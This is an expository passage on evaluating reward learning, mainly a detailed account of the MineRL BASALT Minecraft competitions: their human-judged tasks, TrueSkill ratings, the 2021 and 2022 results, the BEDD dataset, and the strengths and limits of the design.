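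The Hausdorff error measures how well the algorithm has used its data, but not how tightly the data constrain the reward. Suppose an optimal demonstrator always goes to A. Every reward that ranks A first fits this behaviour, including (10, 8, 0) and (10, 0, 8). An algorithm that recovers the full set of these rewards has a Hausdorff error of 0, even though the STARC distance between the two examples above is 0.76.

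The evaluator should therefore also report the largest distance between any two rewards in the recovered set. This corresponds to Skalse and Abate's requirement that rewards be close together if the model predicts the same behaviour for them. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the model of the demonstrator is exactly right, the largest STARC distance is 0 in the environment of the demonstrations. For an optimal demonstrator it is usually large, and recording the same behaviour again does not reduce it.

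Different behaviour can narrow the set of rewards. Suppose a second demonstrator goes to B, and the evaluator knows that this person's choices are at most 3 points worse than the best option. Every reward in the set must then value B within 3 points of A, which rules out (10, 0, 8) and keeps (10, 8, 0). But if the 3-point limit is wrong and B is really 5 points worse than A, the algorithm discards the true reward, and the smaller set gives the evaluator false confidence.

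## Tasks with no written reward, judged by people: the MineRL BASALT competitions

Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one requires a written true reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one. Two examples from the video game Minecraft, in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks, are making a scenic waterfall and building a house that suits its village. Most people can judge the results, but they couldn't turn that judgement into a formula. Both tasks come from MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a pair of competitions at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Teams trained agents to do the tasks, and people then watched recordings of two agents at a time and picked the one that had done the task better.

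### Why the organisers left out the reward

Most benchmarks for reward learning hide a written reward during training, then use it to score the result. VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* calls this practice problematic. In their proposal for the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues objected that such environments may reveal the task, for example through the way episodes end. They chose Minecraft because people pursue many different goals in it. A player who stays alive may be farming, mining or building a castle, so an agent can't work out its task just by surviving.

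A hidden reward also gives researchers a number to tune against, which a team with a real task lacks. The organisers' announcement on AIcrowd, the website that hosted the competition, warned that working without a reward might be slower and more complicated. This proved true, and in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) suspect that the lack of a reward put some people off taking part, because they could not easily judge whether a change had improved their agent.

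In 2022 the organisers added a practice task with a written reward. The agent had to make a diamond shovel and earned points for each new stage of crafting. Teams could use the task to find bugs, but it did not count towards the main prizes.

### The tasks and the rules

Both competitions used the same four tasks. The table gives the 2022 versions, with the factual questions that judges answered about each recording.

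| Task | Instructions to the player | Time limit | Factual questions for the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes | Did the player find and enter a cave? |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode while looking at it, as if taking a photograph | 5 minutes | Did the player create a waterfall, and was it in view at the end? |
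| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Next to a village house, fence in at least two animals of the same kind, with a gate and without harming the village | 5 minutes | Six questions, for example whether the animals could escape and whether the pen had a gate |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and without doing damage, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes | Did the player harm the village? |

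The agent decides when to end the episode, by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022. Stopping at the right moment is therefore part of the task, so an agent that walks into a cave and straight out again has not finished.

In 2021, teams received 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task, but they could ignore them and collect other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons or corrections. Training for all four tasks together could use at most four days on a specified computer and ten hours of live human feedback. An even split would give each task two and a half hours of feedback, enough for 1,800 to 3,000 comparisons at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured for very short clips.

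The rules did not forbid hand-coding, and those in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* explicitly allow domain knowledge, including fixed rules for moving the player and computer vision for detecting objects. AIcrowd's *Challenge rules* for the research track of a sister competition, MineRL Diamond, required a learned model that did not rely on human domain knowledge. BASALT's organisers reasoned that nobody restricts how engineers solve real problems. They hoped averaging scores over four different tasks would favour general methods, but did not require teams to use the same code for each.

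The rules mainly prohibited reading the simulator's internal state, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because that information isn't directly available in the real world. Teams also could not bring in large files. The organisers deleted any over 30 megabytes before retraining an agent, which ruled out most privately trained models.

### From recordings to a ranking

1. The organisers run each agent in Minecraft worlds that the teams have not seen. A number called a seed determines each world, so every agent starts in the same places. The 2022 evaluation used about ten seeds per task.
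2. They pick two agents, one task and one seed, and show a judge the two recordings side by side. In 2022, the program chose pairs that were likely to reduce the uncertainty in the ratings most.
3. The judge reads the task description, answers some specific questions and decides whether the left player, the right player or neither was better. In 2022, the judge also had to justify the choice in at least 100 characters.
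4. The TrueSkill rating system turns the answers into a separate rating for each agent on each task.
5. The organisers normalise the ratings within each task and average them over the four tasks.
6. They read the training code of the leading teams and run it again, with hired contractors supplying any human feedback that it requests. If the retrained agent is much worse than the submitted one and the team cannot explain why, they disqualify the team.

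The last step checks for cheating and does not affect the scores. Without it, a team could train an agent in a forbidden way and submit unrelated code that follows the rules. In 2021, all the retrained agents behaved much like the originals.

### How TrueSkill works

Herbrich, Minka and Graepel introduced TrueSkill in 2006. It represents the estimate of an agent's skill as a normal distribution, with the mean μ as the rating and the standard deviation σ as the uncertainty. The agent's performance in a single match varies around its skill with standard deviation β. The agent that performs better wins, unless the two performances differ by less than a set margin, in which case the match is a draw.

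Suppose A beats B, and ignore the margin for draws. The update starts with

c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B² and t = (μ_A − μ_B)/c,

where t measures how strongly the ratings favoured A. With v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, A's rating rises by σ_A²v/c and B's falls by σ_B²v/c. Each agent's variance σ² is multiplied by 1 − (σ²/c²)v(v + t), so it shrinks.

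New agents usually start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. For two new agents, c is 13.2, t is 0 and v is 0.80. If A wins the first match, its rating rises to 25 + (69.4/13.2) × 0.80 = 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. If A also wins a rematch, it gains only 1.8 more points, because its rating was already higher. If B wins the rematch instead, each rating moves by 5.7 points.

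Each match changes a rating less as the uncertainty falls. Shah and colleagues give a typical uncertainty of 0.7 at the end of the 2021 evaluation. At that stage, with the usual settings, if one of two equally rated agents beats the other, each rating moves by less than 0.1. If there are no draws, an agent needs roughly 110 matches per task to reach an uncertainty of 0.7, against opponents of similar skill whose ratings are already well measured. An agent rated one point above its opponent should win about 57% of their matches.

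### Normalising and averaging

On each task, a rating x becomes (x − m)/max(s, 1), where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. This prevents a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the average.

The minimum of 1 matters when all the agents behave alike. Suppose three agents have ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1. Dividing by their standard deviation of 0.08 would give them scores of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, the same as for agents rated 20, 25 and 30. With the minimum, the first three agents instead score −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

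House-building in 2021 was such a case. Its scores lie between −0.12 and 0.18, so the ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Without the minimum, these small differences would have counted about 11 times as much, and a task on which nobody had made much progress would have affected who won prizes.

### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. A small group of contractors made thousands of comparisons. The table shows the top four teams and the organisers' baseline, which used behavioural cloning.

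| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| BuildVillageHouse | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won because of its score on MakeWaterfall. Its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero, and without MakeWaterfall it would have come fourth. Its agent combined hand-written routines with a navigation policy that imitated the demonstrations, and used an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures to decide when to switch between them. In FindCave, for example, the agent threw its snowball as soon as the classifier indicated with high confidence that it was in a cave.

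The order of the top three is uncertain. On every task except MakeWaterfall, the ratings were close enough for the minimum divisor to apply, so the scores there are in TrueSkill points, each with an uncertainty of around 0.7. If the errors are independent, the average over four tasks has an uncertainty of at least 0.3, but the gaps between first and second place and between second and third are only 0.06 each. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the evaluation might well rank these three teams differently.

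The second-placed team, obsidian, came closest to reward learning. It used inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL that learns from demonstrations how valuable each action is. These values implicitly define both a reward and a policy. The team applied the method to all four tasks with few changes, which the organisers had hoped to encourage. The team also gave the agent a memory, which helped it stay near its waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off. Nobody tested the implied reward on its own, for instance by training a new agent on it.

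NotYourRL did train a separate reward model, but the team was short of time and had a program label the pairs of clips. The program always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted over 80% of these rankings on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. A model could reach this accuracy by recognising human play, without learning anything about caves or waterfalls. The team submitted an agent trained by imitation instead, and suggested that real human comparisons would probably have made the reward more useful.

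None of the top teams used live human feedback during training, so the 2021 ranking gives almost no evidence about rewards learned from human comparisons.

### A pretrained agent in 2022

In 2022, teams could start from Video PreTraining (VPT), a large model from OpenAI that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) reports that one version of VPT obtained diamonds in 20% of its runs. The new baseline was VPT fine-tuned on demonstrations of the BASALT tasks. Agents also had to use the game's normal controls, a requirement that AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* lists among the major changes. To craft an item, for example, an agent had to open the inventory screen.

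VPT changed what the evaluation measured. In 2021, moving around competently could distinguish an agent from the others. In 2022, all the agents could do this and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The share of comparisons that ended in a draw fell from 80% to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. Better agents may not explain the whole drop, because the organisers had also replaced the hired contractors with workers from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

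These workers needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%, and they had to pass a quiz on Minecraft. The organisers still discarded 417 answers, about one in eight, mostly because the written justifications were duplicates or irrelevant. The remaining 3,049 comparisons came from 65 judges, each of whom supplied at most about a tenth of them.

The number of teams rose from 37 to 63. The organisers also recorded two human experts and a random agent. The table gives the main results, with the two experts' results averaged.

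| Agent | Approach | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| GoUp | VPT for movement, object detectors, scripts | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Imitation with more weight on rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
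| Baseline | Imitation on top of VPT | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward learned from comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Aimed to learn a reward from comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | – | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won clearly without reward learning. The team noticed that every task requires the agent to walk around, find a target, then do something there. They used VPT for walking, detectors trained on thousands of labelled images for finding targets, and scripts for most of the rest. To build a house, the agent ran fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. No other team scored above 0.04 on that task.

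The two teams that set out to learn a reward from human comparisons finished slightly below the baseline, and one of them, KABasalt, came last of the 11 teams on the leaderboard. This is weak evidence against reward learning, because the gap was small and both teams had the extra work of making reinforcement learning run on a large pretrained model. KABasalt's main contribution was software that connected VPT to existing reward-learning libraries. The limit of four days on one older graphics card probably also favoured scripts and imitation, which need less training.

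The organisers had foreseen that a high rank might not mean progress on learning from feedback, so they also offered research prizes. Each adviser read descriptions of the methods, watched the agents and picked one team. KABasalt and UniTeam received two votes each, and KAIROS received one. Milani and colleagues say future competitions could adjust the balance between objective rankings and subjective judgements of how interesting a method is.

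### BEDD: reusing the judgements

After the second competition, the organisers published its data so that others could rate new agents without starting from scratch. *BEDD* (the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset), by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), has two parts.

The demonstrations consist of 13,928 videos with 26 million image-action pairs. At 20 images per second, this comes to 361 hours, although the retrospective on the 2022 competition gives a figure of over 600. BEDD counts an episode as a success if the player ended it by hand, as happened in 95% of episodes. One "success" is a cave search that ended in under two seconds, probably through a misclick. Conversely, in 67 episodes the player found a cave but carried on exploring. Anyone who learns a reward from these data should check for such cases, although they make up less than 1% of the episodes.

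The second part contains the 3,049 comparisons among 17 agents: 13 teams' entries, the baseline, the random agent and the two human experts. Together with the more specific questions, they provide 27,905 separate judgements. Some of these questions ask about facts, such as whether a pen contains two animals of the same kind. Others ask the judge to compare the players:

- In FindCave, who searched unfamiliar areas better, and who was better at noticing that they had found a cave?
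- In MakeWaterfall, who chose the better location, and who took the better picture?
- In CreateVillageAnimalPen, who searched for animals more effectively, and who was better at getting them into the pen?
- In BuildVillageHouse, whose house matched the village better, and who avoided placing unnecessary blocks?
- In every task, who seemed more human?

The answers show faults that a single rating would miss. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the human experts did, but the judges rated it well below them on location and the picture. In FindCave, it was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves but poor at finding the caves, so the detector was probably the weak point.

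The random agent is a check on the judges. It should do badly on every question except those about harm, because an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage. Harmlessness alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. If the random agent does well on other questions, the judges may not be paying attention or may have misunderstood the questions.

To rate a new agent, a researcher records it on the published test seeds in the unmodified environment, with only the screen image as its input. BEDD's software then shows judges the new recordings next to the stored ones. The existing agents have ratings, so only the new agent's rating starts with a large uncertainty.

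Human comparisons are still expensive. Those in 2022 cost $14,849, or almost $5 each, and took about five minutes apiece. At 110 matches for each of the four tasks, a new agent would need 440 comparisons, which would cost about $2,100 and take about 37 hours of judging. The original proposal had estimated about $100 per submission.

### Automated judges and newer agents

Milani and colleagues propose using BEDD's comparisons to train a program to predict the judges' choices, which would make testing much cheaper. They intend it for quick feedback during development and still require human judges for the final evaluation. They do not report how often its predictions would match people's choices.

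A program built to predict the human judges' answers needs sensible baselines. Always answering "draw" would match the judges on 44% of the animal-pen comparisons and 37% of all comparisons. A program might also learn to recognise each agent's style and recall how highly people rated it. To test for this, the evaluator can leave every recording of one agent out of the training data, then check the program on that agent's matches. The ratings of human players make a poor test, because almost any program should be able to tell human players from a random agent.

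The tone of the written justifications is not a useful substitute for the ratings. Milani and colleagues classified the justifications as positive, neutral or negative. Comparisons involving a human player got significantly more positive comments, but the random agent and UniTeam did not differ significantly in tone, even though their ratings were far apart.

Some recent work replaces the judges with written criteria. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests its agent and several earlier BASALT agents on the 2022 seeds. It counts FindCave as a success when the agent enters a cave or ravine, and MakeWaterfall when the agent places water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view. The paper gives fairness as the reason, since BASALT's own criteria are deliberately vague.

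Success rates of this kind are easy to reproduce and do not depend on the other entrants, but they test a simpler task. By these criteria, a trickle down a muddy bank counts as much as a beautiful waterfall, and GoUp's agent could score almost as well as a human despite choosing poor locations and taking poor pictures. Training an agent directly on such criteria would also reintroduce a written reward, which BASALT was meant to avoid.

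Other Minecraft benchmarks also measure success by rules. *OpenHA* (2025) compares agents by their success rates on over 800 tasks that people designed and checked. *MineCEraft* (2026) has language-model agents construct buildings from written instructions and grades the results automatically. These benchmarks cover far more tasks than BASALT, but they measure whether an agent met stated conditions rather than whether people would prefer its work.

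It is therefore hard to say how close today's agents are to human players on the original tasks. Milani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no agent had reached human level, but they based this on recordings from 2022, and agents have changed a great deal since then. A success rate from 2026 cannot be converted into a TrueSkill rating, so judges would have to compare the new recordings with the old ones. The human standard is also demanding, because the two experts co-wrote BEDD and knew the tasks well.

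### Strengths and limits of the design

BASALT tests everything a team would have to do in practice: decide what to ask people, collect the answers, train an agent and judge when it is good enough. The tasks include requirements that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as matching the style of a village. The rules can be simple because any honest way of doing the task counts as progress. Shah and colleagues report that teams had hardly any questions about the rules.

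The main drawback for evaluating rewards is that the judges rate policies rather than rewards. As with the rollout method, a good reward can lead to a bad agent if training fails. In BASALT, an agent can also win without any learned reward. GoUp's victory is evidence for its combination of scripts and detectors, and KABasalt's last place doesn't establish that its reward was wrong.

A team can test the learned reward more directly by entering two versions of the same agent, one from before training on that reward and one from after, and having judges compare them. Suppose the second version wins 60 of 100 comparisons that do not end in a draw. The 95% interval for its true share of wins runs from about 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to conclude that training on the reward helped. If 44% of comparisons are draws, as with the animal pens, getting 100 without a draw takes about 180 comparisons,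 which would cost almost $900 at the 2022 price. A third version, trained for the same time on a constant reward, would show whether the improvement came from the learned reward or just from further training.

An agent's rating also depends on the other agents it is compared with. The baseline scored −0.21 in 2021 and −0.32 in 2022, although the 2022 baseline started from VPT and could already navigate. It faced stronger opponents, and the 2022 results included human experts. Shah and colleagues warn that scores from different years are therefore not comparable. Including the same recordings in every round, which BEDD makes possible, would solve much of the problem.

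Collecting more comparisons averages out judges' random errors but not a consistent bias, as with the labels used to train rewards. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues did not consider bias a major problem for a competition, because teams could find out how judges would judge their agents and design them accordingly. They accepted that in real applications the judgements would also have to reflect what is actually valuable. Checking the written justifications removes careless answers, but not those of a careful judge who values the wrong things.

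Reliable judging also takes time. In 2021, a public leaderboard based on comparisons by participants and visitors was meant to guide teams during the competition. It had too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. In 2022, the organisers instead watched a single recording per task and graded it from 1 (random) to 5 (human level), but they used these grades only as a rough guide for the teams. After the first competition, they recommended allowing at least three months for the final evaluation.

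Because the tasks, seeds and judgements are public, researchers may also overfit to these few tasks and mistake the result for general progress, as Milani and colleagues warn. Teams could also overfit to simple statistics that they might monitor during training, such as the number of blocks placed. An agent that places no blocks has not built a house, but training it to place as many as possible would probably not produce one.
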